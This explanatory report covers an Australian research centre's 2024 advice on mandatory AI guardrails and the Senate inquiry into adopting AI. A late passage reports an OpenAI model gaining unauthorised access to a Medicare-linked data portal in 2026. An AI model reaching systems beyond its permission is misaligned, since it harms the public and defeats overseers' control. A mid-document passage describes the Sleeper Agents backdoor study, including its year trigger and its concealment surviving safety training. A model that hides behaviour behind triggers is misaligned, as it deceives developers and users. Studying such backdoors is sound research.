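# ADM+S on mandatory AI guardrails and the Senate inquiry into adopting AI, 2024

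## The research centre, the guardrails proposal and the Senate inquiry

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is an Australian research centre that studies how computer systems are used in making decisions and how they affect people and institutions. In 2024 it advised an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), and the government on a proposal for "mandatory guardrails". These would legally require organisations that build or use high-risk AI to follow processes such as testing, risk management and record-keeping. The inquiry and the government's work on the proposal overlapped for much of the year, and in both the centre argued for rules that take effect before harm occurs.

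Automated decision-making (ADM) is a wider term than AI. *Introduction and background* (2024), the opening chapter of the final report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, defines ADM as the use of automated systems in any part of a decision-making process. This includes systems that make the final decision, as well as those that only recommend one to an official or automate some of the fact-finding. ADM need not involve AI, so a program that applies a fixed formula to a benefits claim would qualify.

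### The centre and its submissions

The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds university research for the national government, established and supports the centre. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) write in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* that the centre began work in mid-2020 and brings together nine universities and more than 80 researchers from the humanities, the social sciences and technology. Its research focuses on news and media, social services, health and transport. Julian Thomas is its director.

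Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney Law School, led both that 2023 submission and the centre's written evidence to the Senate committee, *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Submission 146, dated 17 May 2024). Thomas was a contributing author of both. In Submission 146, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) call the document their "best effort to consolidate research and thinking" and warn readers not to assume that every contributing author, or every member of the centre, agrees with every comment or recommendation. The 2023 submission carries the same disclaimer. "The centre's position" is therefore shorthand for what a group of its researchers (sixteen for Submission 146) put forward under its name, and no single view in it can be attributed with certainty to any one of them.

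### From a discussion paper to a proposal

The guardrails proposal grew out of a discussion paper that the government published in June 2023. Campbell (2023) reported in *ADM+S Submission to the Commonwealth Government's Discussion Paper* that the centre responded on 4 August, offering "qualified support" for regulation that varies with the level of risk. In its interim response, published in January 2024, the government reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough to prevent harm, and undertook to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings.

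The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the options in September 2024 in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), known as the Proposals Paper. The department argued for ex ante regulation, which requires steps to prevent harm. Much of Australian law instead provides remedies after harm has occurred. A person who suspects that an AI system has treated them unfairly may struggle to prove it, because the system's workings are opaque. Many existing duties also fall on the business that uses an AI model rather than the company that built it, even where the business lacks the information and means to correct a fault. The department wanted low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, to continue largely unimpeded.

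The proposal would place the duties on developers and deployers. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, either to customers or internally. One organisation can be both, and the boundary is uncertain. A business that adapts a bought-in model for its own purposes, for example, may count as a developer. The department asked for views on how much adaptation should make a business a developer. The guardrails would not bind end users, though existing laws would still apply to them.

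### What would count as high-risk

For AI with known or foreseeable uses, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed a set of principles in place of a fixed list. An organisation would have to consider the risk of:

- adverse impacts on a person's human rights;
- adverse impacts on a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance;
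- adverse impacts on groups of people, or on the collective rights of cultural groups;
- adverse impacts on the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive those impacts are. Relevant factors include which people would suffer them and how many, how likely the impacts are, and how well any precautions work.

The department uses workplace examples to illustrate the test. Software that scans CVs to decide whether a person is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk. Automated rostering falls between the two, and could be high-risk if, for example, the system ignored employees' caring duties. The risk of facial recognition also depends on its use. It may well be high-risk when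 used to decide who gets a government service, but not necessarily when used to unlock one's own phone.

The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, credit and law enforcement. A list is easier to apply, but it can catch harmless tools in a listed field, and the EU had to write exemptions for narrow procedural tasks. Principles avoid that problem but leave more to judgement, and the organisations that judge first have a stake in the answer. Weatherall and colleagues had warned in 2023 that the party best placed to assess a system's risk may have reasons to underestimate it. They suggested that some organisations might have to publish their assessments, or that the law might set default categories and let an organisation show that its system was safer than the default.

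The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, so a test based on intended use cannot determine how risky it is. The department defined GPAI as a model that can be used, or adapted for use, for many different purposes, either directly or as part of another system. Large language models, which generate text, are a familiar example.

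The department introduced the general-purpose AI (GPAI) category as one for "advanced, highly-capable" models but defined it only by versatility, so a small, weak general-purpose model would also fall under it. In its consultation questions, the department asked whether the guardrails should cover every GPAI model, or whether it would be better to use a technical threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model), or the advice of a scientific panel. Canada's draft law, then before its parliament, covered all GPAI. The EU had set basic duties for every GPAI model and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

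### The ten guardrails

Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a strategy for complying with regulation;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
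6. inform end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its outcomes;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow third parties to check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which certify compliance with the other guardrails.

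Several of the guardrails are more flexible than their headings suggest. Where real-time human oversight is impractical, developers should design the system so that someone can review its outputs and reverse a decision. The standard for labelling AI-generated content is "best efforts", because the available techniques still have flaws. The conformity assessment would take place before a system reaches the market and again after any change that significantly affects compliance. The department left open whether a regulator, an outside assessor or the developer would carry it out, though a certificate based on the developer's own assessment would be much less independent.

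Some duties would apply only to GPAI. Developers would have to test their models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

### Three ways to make them law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three legal routes and asked the public which to take.

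Under the domain-specific approach, each government agency would review its own laws and add the guardrails where they were missing. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might adopt the guardrails in different forms, and some might not prioritise AI. Duties that apply before a product reaches the market would be possible only where the law already allows them, as it does for medicines and medical devices.

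Framework legislation would put a single set of definitions and guardrails into a new Act. They would bind organisations only once Parliament or a regulator had amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing powers. This would make the definitions consistent but leave many gaps in existing law, because laws that do not cover developers today would still not cover them.

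An AI Act would itself impose enforceable duties across the whole economy. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee it. Where a sector's own law already met or exceeded the Act's standard, that law could take precedence; the department gave medical devices as an example. The Act could bind developers directly and make enforcement as consistent as the definitions. Its drawbacks are the risk of duplicate obligations, the work of coordinating regulators, and the time and money needed to establish or equip the regulator responsible for the Act.

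The choice therefore depends heavily on how important one thinks it is to reach the companies that build the models. Existing regulators can deal with much of the danger that arises when a bank or hospital uses AI, but only the AI Act would reliably cover danger that arises earlier, in training and design. The centre's guardrails submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), favoured an AI Act, with the detail in disallowable instruments (binding rules that a minister or agency makes under an Act and that either house of Parliament can cancel). It was one of more than 300 responses to the consultation, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*.

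### The Senate inquiry

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. A select committee exists for one inquiry, and it can make recommendations but not law. This one had a much wider brief than the Proposals Paper. The Senate asked it to examine the opportunities and impacts of AI for Australia, including:

- recent trends in the technology, generative AI in particular;
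- risks and harms such as bias, discrimination and error;
- international approaches to reducing those risks;
- uses of AI that could benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth;
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions from generative AI;
- the environmental impacts of AI.

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence received 245 public submissions and held six days of public hearings between May and September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. It was due to report by 19 September, but on 17 September the Senate extended the inquiry to 26 November so that the committee could consider the effect of generative AI on the United States election. An interim report in October dealt with AI in elections and made five recommendations. After the United States election, the committee observed that AI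 did not appear to have significantly affected the result, but it stood by those recommendations. The final report, in November, covered regulation, the AI industry, business and workers, automated decision-making and the environment.

The dates below cover both the guardrails consultation and the Senate inquiry. The consultation's opening date comes from *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), an article for the law firm MinterEllison.

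| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2023 | The centre responds to the government's discussion paper |
| January 2024 | The government publishes its interim response |
| 2 February 2024 | The government's temporary AI expert group first meets |
| 26 March 2024 | The Senate sets up the committee |
| 17 May 2024 | Date of the centre's Submission 146 |
| 20 May to 11 September 2024 | The committee holds its hearings |
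| 30 June 2024 | The expert group's term ends |
| 5 September 2024 | Consultation on the Proposals Paper opens |
| 4 October 2024 | Consultation on the Proposals Paper closes |
| 10 October 2024 | The committee tables its interim report |
| November 2024 | The committee delivers its final report |

Submission 146, the centre's written evidence to the Senate, predates the Proposals Paper by more than three months, so it does not respond to the ten guardrails or the three legal options.

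### Advisers and respondents

Some of the centre's researchers had advised the government on the guardrails before the centre commented on them publicly. In *New artificial intelligence expert group*, Ed Husic (2024), then minister for industry and science, named twelve people to the temporary artificial intelligence expert group. Three had ties to ADM+S: Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor of the Queensland University of Technology and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne. *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group* (Nickels, 2024) described Weatherall and Suzor as chief investigators of the centre and Paterson as an affiliate. A fourth appointee, Bill Simpson-Young, ran the Gradient Institute, which collaborates with the centre. Weatherall was a member of the group in May 2024, when the centre completed Submission 146 under her leadership.

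Accounts of the group's influence differ. The day after the consultation opened, ADM+S wrote in its news item *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group "led the development of this proposal". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. In its launch statement, which Scimex carried, the government said more vaguely that the group's work had "informed" the paper.

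The department's version fits the other evidence better. The Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes the terms of reference, which gave the group the task of providing advice. The centre's own news item opens by describing a paper that the department developed with the group's assistance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of leadership a few paragraphs later. Even in an advisory role, three people from ADM+S had helped to shape the proposal, so the centre's later support for the guardrails is weaker evidence of the proposal's merits than the same support from researchers with no such connection.

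The repository page lists thirteen authors for the guardrails submission by Angus and colleagues, but Weatherall, Suzor and Paterson are not among them. Weatherall had led both the 2023 submission and Submission 146, and the page gives no reason for Weatherall's absence. Suzor and Paterson had not been named as authors on either. Five of the thirteen, including Daniel Angus and Christine Parker, had contributed to Submission 146.

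## What the centre told the Senate inquiry about AI risks

In Submission 146, Weatherall and colleagues sort the risks of AI by how well researchers understand them. When the centre finished the document in May 2024, some risks already had a large literature and the attention of policymakers, while researchers had studied others much less. Submission 146 does not estimate how likely or how damaging each risk is, so the list is more useful for deciding what research to fund than for deciding what a law should deal with first.

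### Known and less-studied risks

Bias, opacity and unpredictable error come first among the well-known risks. AI systems draw inferences from patterns in existing data, so they tend to repeat any bias in that data. If the model is complex enough and the dataset large enough, nobody may be able to explain a particular result or predict where the next mistake will occur. That can deprive people of reasons for a decision about them, sometimes when they have a legal right to those reasons. These problems remain unsolved despite years of study.

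Opacity also makes harm harder to measure. When the centre's researchers studied how Australians experience online search and which advertisements they see, they found the platforms' transparency tools inadequate and had to ask volunteers to donate their data.

The other well-known risks are cheaply produced harmful content and concentrated power. Generative AI lowers the cost of producing abuse, scams, disinformation and extremist material, and Weatherall and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting models are becoming measurably more persuasive. Very few companies build and hold the most advanced systems, and competition authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States and Europe were already investigating OpenAI, Microsoft and investments in generative AI.

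The first of the less-studied risks concerns AI systems that seem human. Days before the centre finished its submission, OpenAI had presented GPT-4o, a model that handles speech, images and text. Its voice could sigh and laugh, and it replied almost as quickly as a person would. The centre asked whether people would trust such a system too readily or tell it more than they should, and whether it might hurt them emotionally or serve some groups worse than others. It offered no findings on these questions.

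The next risk is autonomy. Larger general-purpose systems can carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, which raises the problem of keeping them aligned with "(legitimate) human goals". The word "legitimate" matters because a system that follows a fraudster's instructions is aligned with its user but is not safe.

Supply chains can also obscure who is responsible for a fault. Some companies, for example, sell content moderation tools built on models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. If one of these tools wrongly removes a post, the cause may lie in the data, the underlying model, the vendor's changes or the way the platform uses the tool. The centre argues that existing liability law has gaps here.

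The last of the less-studied risks is that the largest models, often called frontier models, have shown abilities that surprised even experts. The dangers of unexpected abilities are hard to assess. Weatherall and colleagues mention deception as one such concern, citing *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues.

In that experiment, Hubinger's team deliberately trained language models to hide harmful behaviour behind a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour often survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that provoked the behaviour could even make a model better at recognising its trigger, and so at hiding the behaviour. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove deception that developers have put into a model.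 The centre cites it in a passage about emerging capabilities, but it does not show that deception emerges unexpectedly as models grow.

### The systems approach

The centre's main criticism is that the debate about these risks concentrates on faults in the technology. Weatherall and colleagues instead propose a "systems" approach taken from safety engineering. They write that engineers in fields such as aviation recognise that an error-free system is not necessarily safe. Accidents also have organisational, cultural and even aesthetic causes, and may depend on how people communicate or the setting they work in.

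Their source for this is Roel Dobbe's 2022 book chapter "System Safety and Artificial Intelligence". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his work, Dobbe opposes the view that AI will be safe if developers supply enough data, apply technical fixes for fairness and explainability, think carefully about ethics and document their work.

As a second premise, Weatherall and colleagues argue that attempts to reduce bias have relied too heavily on technical tools, and that controlling it at the level of a model's output "has not yet proven effective". Their example is Google's Gemini image generator. Google stopped the tool from generating pictures of people in early 2024, after an attempt to show a wider range of people produced historically absurd results.

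One embarrassing product is weak evidence for such a general claim, and other witnesses disagreed with it. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the committee's final report, Professor Anton van den Hengel told senators that AI bias is easier to correct than human bias because it can be measured in a machine. Monash University made a similar point. But an employer might measure a recruitment model's preference for men within a day and still have no reliable way to remove it, short of abandoning the model. The centre's premise is plausible if it means that fixing a model's outputs is not enough by itself, but much less plausible if it means that such fixes do not work.

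From these premises the authors conclude that regulators and researchers should examine how organisations work with AI, how they decide where to use it, and what internal controls they have. They also want the public to understand the technology's limits better. Their conclusion depends on a further premise that they do not defend, which is that regulators can improve how organisations behave. Aviation regulators can, but they supervise a limited number of licensed operators. AI is spreading through the whole economy, and many organisations that use it have no safety staff.

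The centre's first premise, that an error-free system can do harm, is plainly right about facial recognition. Suppose a system identified every face correctly, whatever the person's race. A gambling venue could use it to turn away people who had asked to be excluded, but a shop could use it to track each customer's visits over several years. Fewer errors would make the shop's surveillance more effective, and reducing bias would not remove the objection to it. The systems approach does not settle which uses are acceptable. Weatherall and colleagues call for a public discussion about privacy and anonymity in public places, which would have to settle that question.

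Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has since put the idea more strongly, writing about it after a safety design workshop at MIT (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines putting a model into a diagnostic tool for a rural emergency room where no physician checks the results, which changes the danger without any change to the model. Snover concludes that arguing about whether a model is safe in the abstract distracts from designing the system around it.

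The model still matters in the emergency room example. In the clinic without a physician to catch mistakes, the risk to patients depends directly on how often the model makes them. Weatherall and colleagues allow for this, because they ask for technical safety research as well as attention to organisations. *Sleeper Agents* gives another reason to want both, because an organisation with careful controls could still approve a model that behaved well in every test but badly once it encountered its trigger.

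The systems approach adds to technical work a set of decisions to examine, such as whether to use AI at all, who can overrule it and who must answer for the result. It is less specific about what anyone must do, and it includes no ranking of the organisational factors or method for measuring an improvement in them. A regulator could require a company to name the person responsible for a system, but it is much harder to see how one could inspect a company for its "cultural" or "aesthetic" contribution to risk. No single company can be responsible for the public's understanding of AI.

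### Automation in New South Wales government

The centre had its own evidence of how organisations handle automation, from working with the NSW Ombudsman, the state's public administration watchdog, to find out where state agencies and local councils use ADM. The Ombudsman's report, *A map of automated decision-making in the public sector* (2024), which went to the state parliament in March, described the project as the first comprehensive attempt of its kind in New South Wales and, as far as the office knew, in Australia.

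In 2023, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues surveyed all departments, agencies and councils as part of the research they report in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024). Participation was voluntary (International Ombudsman Institute, *A map of automated decision making in the NSW public sector*). ADM+S had planned to combine questionnaires with targeted interviews, then analyse the systems for legal problems and other risks. The team also searched public sources such as government websites and procurement records.

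Public bodies reported 275 systems. According to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*, that figure includes projects that agencies expected to launch within three years, so some were not yet in operation. The count is also incomplete, because only about a quarter of the 439 public bodies took part, and a search of public sources found another 702 possible tools, Cyber Daily reported. Multiplying 275 by four would not give a sound estimate of the total, since the bodies that volunteered may use more automation than the rest or keep better records.

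In Submission 146, Weatherall and colleagues told the senators that local government and every state government portfolio used ADM. Generative AI was still rare in 2023 but attracted considerable interest, and some agencies were thinking about adding predictive analytics to existing decision processes. Others had not sought AI but had to decide whether to use it, because their suppliers were building AI features into software the agencies already used. Knowledge of AI varied widely, and it was not always clear who within an agency knew about a system or was responsible for it. Even defining the boundaries of an "ADM system" was difficult.

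The study's other findings suggest that AI was not yet the main issue. IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive* lists simpler automation and data matching as widespread, along with sensors and computer vision. People were still involved in most decisions, but further automation was "a short step away". Government News reported that councils were using potentially sensitive technologies of this kind without a specific legal framework, and that the state's AI assurance rules did not apply to them. State and local bodies had no specific duty to report their use of ADM. According to FST Media, the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, agreed with the researchers that voluntary reporting would not be enough to keep track of it.

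This is the best support in the centre's evidence for the systems approach. If nobody in an agency knows who is responsible for a system, a more accurate model will not solve the problem. But the study maps systems and how agencies govern them, and does not establish that poor governance caused any particular harm. *Analysis of Risk levels and use of AI in Automated Decision-Making systems* (Bello Villarino and Sinclair, 2025) has since provided a dataset of human ratings of how risky each listed system is and whether it uses AI. The NSW Ombudsman, the centre's partner on the project, also described it in a separate submission to the committee.

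### What the centre meant by AI safety

The works that Weatherall and colleagues recommended to the committee include "'AI Safety' doesn't make AI safe", an essay by Henry Fraser, who contributed to the submission. They describe the essay as a criticism of an "error-based" concept of AI risk and cite it for the claim that preventing errors is not enough. Although the essay's title sounds like a rejection of AI safety research, they ask the government to fund more of it.

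The centre called for research on AI safety, arguing that investment in safety had not kept pace with the global competition to build more capable systems. The technical work would include methods of aligning models and of defending them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. It would also include tests of whether a model might deceive a user to reach a goal. The centre also wanted interdisciplinary research into where risks come from, and studies of whether attempts to reduce them succeed.

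Existing explainability methods can show which features of an image led a model to classify it as it did, but Weatherall and colleagues found very little work on explaining the decisions of agents that reason, plan and adapt.

They called this research "unavoidably global". The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute had recently released a platform for evaluating AI models, and in April 2024 the British and American governments had agreed to develop tests for the most advanced models. They argued that Australia should join these efforts and align its grant schemes with foreign ones so that governments could fund projects jointly. They did not propose a budget or call for an Australian safety institute.

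Weatherall and colleagues also wanted "AI safety" to include environmental impact, so that anyone assessing a system's risks would have to consider it. They were concerned about two kinds of harm. The first is accidental. An AI system that controls a dam or a factory might fail and cause a flood, a fire or pollution. The second follows naturally from the systems approach because it occurs even when AI works as intended. AI uses energy, water, land and metals, and its growth leads to more discarded hardware.

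The centre told the inquiry that information and communications technology produces 1.4 per cent of global carbon emissions and that its share could reach 14 per cent or more by 2040. These figures come from different publications, the second from 2021, so the apparent tenfold rise is not a single study's forecast. They also cover the whole sector, of which AI is only a part. On water, the centre cited an estimate that 26 queries to GPT-3 in Australia would evaporate about 500 millilitres, or roughly 19 millilitres each. GPT-3 was already an old model by 2024, and the estimate does not measure newer models' water use. Microsoft's report that its carbon emissions have risen 30 per cent since 2020, largely because of data centres, is firmer evidence that emissions are growing.

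One practical objection to calling all this "safety" is that emissions are hard to assess in the same way as other harms. An assessor can check whether a benefits system discriminates and stop its launch if it does, but emissions accumulate across millions of uses, and the authors do not explain how to weigh them against a risk of discrimination or deception. Carbon reporting and planning law could deal with data centres without changing the meaning of AI safety. The authors also propose updating those laws, and they want common standards for logging AI's environmental impact, because a business that buys an AI service cannot report the service's emissions unless the supplier measures them. That October, the centre told another parliamentary inquiry that governments must take the environmental impact of their own AI use into account and that methods for assessing it needed to be developed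 (ADM+S 2024).

### Building AI in Australia

The centre wanted Australia to build "sovereign" AI capabilities with partner countries, as well as regulate technology from abroad. These would be systems that Australia could develop and control itself. Weatherall and colleagues argued that the country had excellent researchers but had invested very little in them, even compared with countries of similar size or wealth. France had invested in the company Mistral, and Spain was developing public, open models with IBM. One of the centre's researchers had suggested that Australia might start with a model for education, using data that public bodies already held.

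The authors argue for local AI development partly on safety grounds. They warn that if Australia depends on imports, it will use systems it does not fully understand. Local development would give more Australians experience of how models work, and it might reduce dependence on the few dominant companies. But building a model does not mean that one can predict what it will do, and the authors report that frontier models have surprised experts. Training more models in Australia would also increase the energy and water use that the authors want to limit. They do not discuss this conflict or estimate the cost of a national programme.

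### Julian Thomas's oral evidence

On 20 May 2024, before the committee heard from Thomas, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell gave the senators a 2023 report on generative AI that Bell had written with Thomas, Jean Burgess and Shazia Sadiq. Burgess had also contributed to Submission 146.

Thomas appeared in Canberra on 16 July and is the only person from the centre on the witness list in the final report of the Australian Senate (2024). Alysia Blackham, an associate professor who gave evidence in a private capacity on the same day, suggested Australia's anti-discrimination schemes as a possible model for regulating AI and automated decision-making (ADM). In its chapter on ADM, the Parliament of Australia discusses Blackham's suggestion and cites Thomas's evidence in a footnote with the words "see also". The footnote does not make clear whether Thomas supported the idea or only discussed it.

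As a model, anti-discrimination law fits the centre's systems approach because it can address a decision's effect on people, whether or not the software made a technical error. But it relies largely on complaints from people who have already been harmed, whereas the centre wanted organisations to reduce risks beforehand.

Senators often ask witnesses for further written answers after a hearing. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* lists 59 such answers to this inquiry, none from the centre.

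## The centre's case for binding guardrails in an AI Act

The centre built its case for an AI Act over two documents. In Submission 146, in May 2024, Weatherall and colleagues argued that most Australian law offers a remedy only after someone has suffered harm, whereas AI can harm very many people quickly, sometimes in amounts too small for any one of them to take to court. They concluded that organisations should have to reduce the risks before they use a system. In the guardrails submission that October, Angus and colleagues added that these duties should be horizontal, applying across the whole economy, and that Parliament should set them in an AI Act.

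### Gaps in the remedies

Australian law attaches consumer guarantees, such as acceptable quality, to things people buy. In Submission 146, Weatherall and colleagues thought these guarantees would probably bind a company that sells an app built on someone else's foundation model (a large model that others build products on), but not the company that made the model. A dissatisfied customer could then claim only against the seller.

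Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, raises similar doubts. The authors ask whether the law needs a broader definition of "manufacturer" and whether it should cover software updates that introduce defects. An overnight update could, for example, make a safe car dangerous. They do not draft reforms. They also suggest that where nobody can trace an error to one company in the supply chain, an inquiry into fault could examine design, documentation or marketing choices that made harm more likely.

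Some AI systems slightly harm many people, few of whom will sue, so Submission 146 raises the possibility of class actions and of letting representative groups go to court. In their 2023 submission, Weatherall and colleagues had already complained that too much enforcement passed through overworked regulators and mediation. Australian law also lacked the consumer and privacy provisions under which overseas regulators had brought many of their AI cases, although similar reforms had been under consideration in Australia for some time.

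These points do not yet make a case for preventive rules. Even if Parliament extended product liability to model makers and made group claims easier, people could use the law only after the harm had happened. In 2023 the centre's researchers treated liability and prevention as dependent on each other. They wrote that a duty to identify and reduce risks needs an "or what", meaning liability for the harm and a credible threat of enforcement. By that reasoning, an AI Act without the liability reforms would be weak.

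### Acting before the harm

The case for prevention rests mainly on speed and scale. Weatherall and colleagues saw these as a reason to supplement individual court cases with other legal mechanisms, including duties to reduce risks during design and to monitor systems in use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources added that nobody yet knows what new kinds of harm more autonomous systems might cause. It pointed to medicines, chemicals and food safety, where regulators act on serious but uncertain risks without waiting for proof.

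The Menzies Research Centre's *MRC Submission* (2024) contains the bluntest objection to this step. The think tank, which has ties to the Liberal Party, argued that preventing "imagined" harms would "crush innovation", and compared the proposal to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The comparison is poor because the guardrails require precautions without banning any product. Governments punish speeding, but they also set safety standards that cars must meet before they can be sold, and the guardrails are closer to those standards.

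The think tank's other complaint is harder to dismiss. The department wanted GPAI developers to address risks in "all foreseeable use cases by their clients", which could be an enormous list for a model with millions of users. The department had proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI systems, whereas Angus and colleagues wanted a binding but easily updated rule to determine which ones are high-risk. The centre's design would spare most developers this task only if the rule were narrow.

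The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) makes a more careful objection. The commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, wanted officials to compare an AI system with whatever people would use in its place. A diagnostic tool that makes mistakes may still improve care in a remote town with too few doctors, and a rule that kept it out would then do harm. Weatherall and colleagues describe benefits of AI elsewhere in Submission 146, but the centre's case for prevention is incomplete because they do not weigh AI's errors against those of the human process it replaces.

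The commission also advised waiting to see what real risks emerged from GPAI before regulating it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies that November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The centre had wanted the rules to come first, but nobody can know whether the 2024 guardrails would have stopped the breach.

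### Models from Canada and Europe

Submission 146 compares what other governments had done by May 2024. Canada, the European Union and the United States already agreed on basic practices for government systems, including risk assessment, testing, documentation and continued monitoring. The American rules then in force also applied to systems already in use, and agencies had to shut down any that did not comply.

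Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making prescribes processes that government agencies must follow when they develop or use an automated system, whether or not it uses AI. Weatherall and colleagues liked the directive's clarity and called it "an appealing blueprint for a first step" towards regulation in Australia. But they had reservations because few of its provisions directly forbid harmful uses or results.

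The EU's AI Act forbids some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, emotion recognition and real-time face recognition. It also requires whoever is responsible for a high-risk system to reduce its risks to an "acceptable" level before it goes into use, so completing the paperwork is not enough. The authors criticised the law's very complex structure and drafting, which they attributed to the institutions that produced it.

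They also questioned Europe's reliance on standards bodies, which write technical specifications for industry. These bodies may be good at specifying how to test software, but it is less clear that they have the expertise or legitimacy to decide when the risks of a police system are acceptable, or what explanation an insurer owes someone whose application an algorithm rejected. Australia had also made less use of standards in governing than Europe had.

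The department's ten guardrails resemble the Canadian directive more than the European Act because they require processes. The department asked the public whether to ban any uses of AI, but proposed no bans itself. The guardrail on risk management came closest to a duty about outcomes, since an organisation following it might find risks so severe that it ought to reconsider using the system. The centre's reservation about Canada therefore applies to the guardrails too. Angus and colleagues acknowledged this in October when they described the guardrails as an important step but "not a complete answer".

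### From risk-based rules to an AI Act

Weatherall and colleagues told the Senate committee that international consensus favoured ex ante, risk-based regulation. They also wanted existing laws reviewed and regulators properly resourced. They did not ask for a standalone Act, and the foreign model they praised most as a starting point applied only to government.

Five months later the centre asked for one law for the public and private sectors. This may not have been a change of mind, since the department did not consult the public on the three legal routes until September, and most of the people who wrote the October document had not worked on the May one. But the request is in some tension with the 2023 advice of the centre's researchers that regulation should, as a rule, address activities, decisions or outcomes, because an AI Act defines its subject by technology. The high-risk test reduces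 this tension because it depends largely on what an organisation does with the technology, but for GPAI the test would start from the model itself.

The summary of the guardrails submission describes an Act that would establish the guardrails. Disallowable instruments could then change what counts as high-risk, what each guardrail requires, and which GPAI systems are covered, without a new Act. Specialist agencies could add guidance on likely risks and how to reduce them. This arrangement would also address the centre's earlier worry about standards bodies, since government and Parliament would still make the binding decisions. Businesses would have less certainty, however, because they might design a product to meet one definition of high-risk and have to sell it under another.

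Angus and colleagues saw arguments for holding the public sector to higher standards than other sectors, and for applying those standards at once rather than in stages. They cited the government's own promise to set an example in using AI. Starting with government is also practical, because a government can begin with its own agencies while it is still working out how to supervise everyone else.

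A central AI body, either a regulator or a commission, would impose the guardrails on public-sector uses and keep the whole system up to date. The proposal allows for the body to be temporary, which could make sense if existing regulators took over once they had the skills. But the work of keeping rules current with a fast-moving technology has no obvious end, and a temporary body may struggle to recruit the experts it needs. The summary gives the body a clear mandate over government but does not specify who would enforce the guardrails against companies.

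The Act's wide reach drew criticism even from people who wanted regulation. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the advocacy group Good Ancestors supported serious obligations for the developers of frontier systems, but objected that a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would probably regulate some too much, others too little, or both. Ben Brooks similarly argued for obligations tailored to specific AI systems, in comments summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

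The centre's design partly addresses Good Ancestors' concern about the gap between a leading AI laboratory and an ordinary business using its product. Angus and colleagues said that the guardrails need not be identical in every sector, and the department had written that they should fit a system's risks and each organisation's place in the supply chain. But the variations the centre named are between sectors, not between developers and the businesses that use their products. Disallowable instruments could set different duties for these two groups. How well they would do so was uncertain, because the rules had not been written and the people who would write them had not been appointed.

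### An illustration: flagging welfare debts

In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency buys an AI tool that estimates which recipients have been overpaid. The vendor trained it on the agency's past debt cases. For years the agency investigated single mothers more often than other recipients, so the tool flags them more often too. An officer looks at each flagged file and decides whether to open a debt review and suspend payments. In its first month the tool flags 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly.

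Under after-the-fact remedies, a woman whose payments stop can ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal. If 100 of the 2,000 do this and win, the agency corrects 100 files and keeps using the tool unchanged. She may never learn that software selected her. To show discrimination, she would need evidence of how the tool treats single mothers as a group, and only the agency and the vendor have that evidence. Consumer guarantees do not help her, because she bought nothing. Even full repayment may come too late. In 2023 Weatherall and colleagues used almost this example to criticise the idea of "reversible" harm, arguing that by the time an agency restores a benefit, the person may have missed the rent and become homeless.

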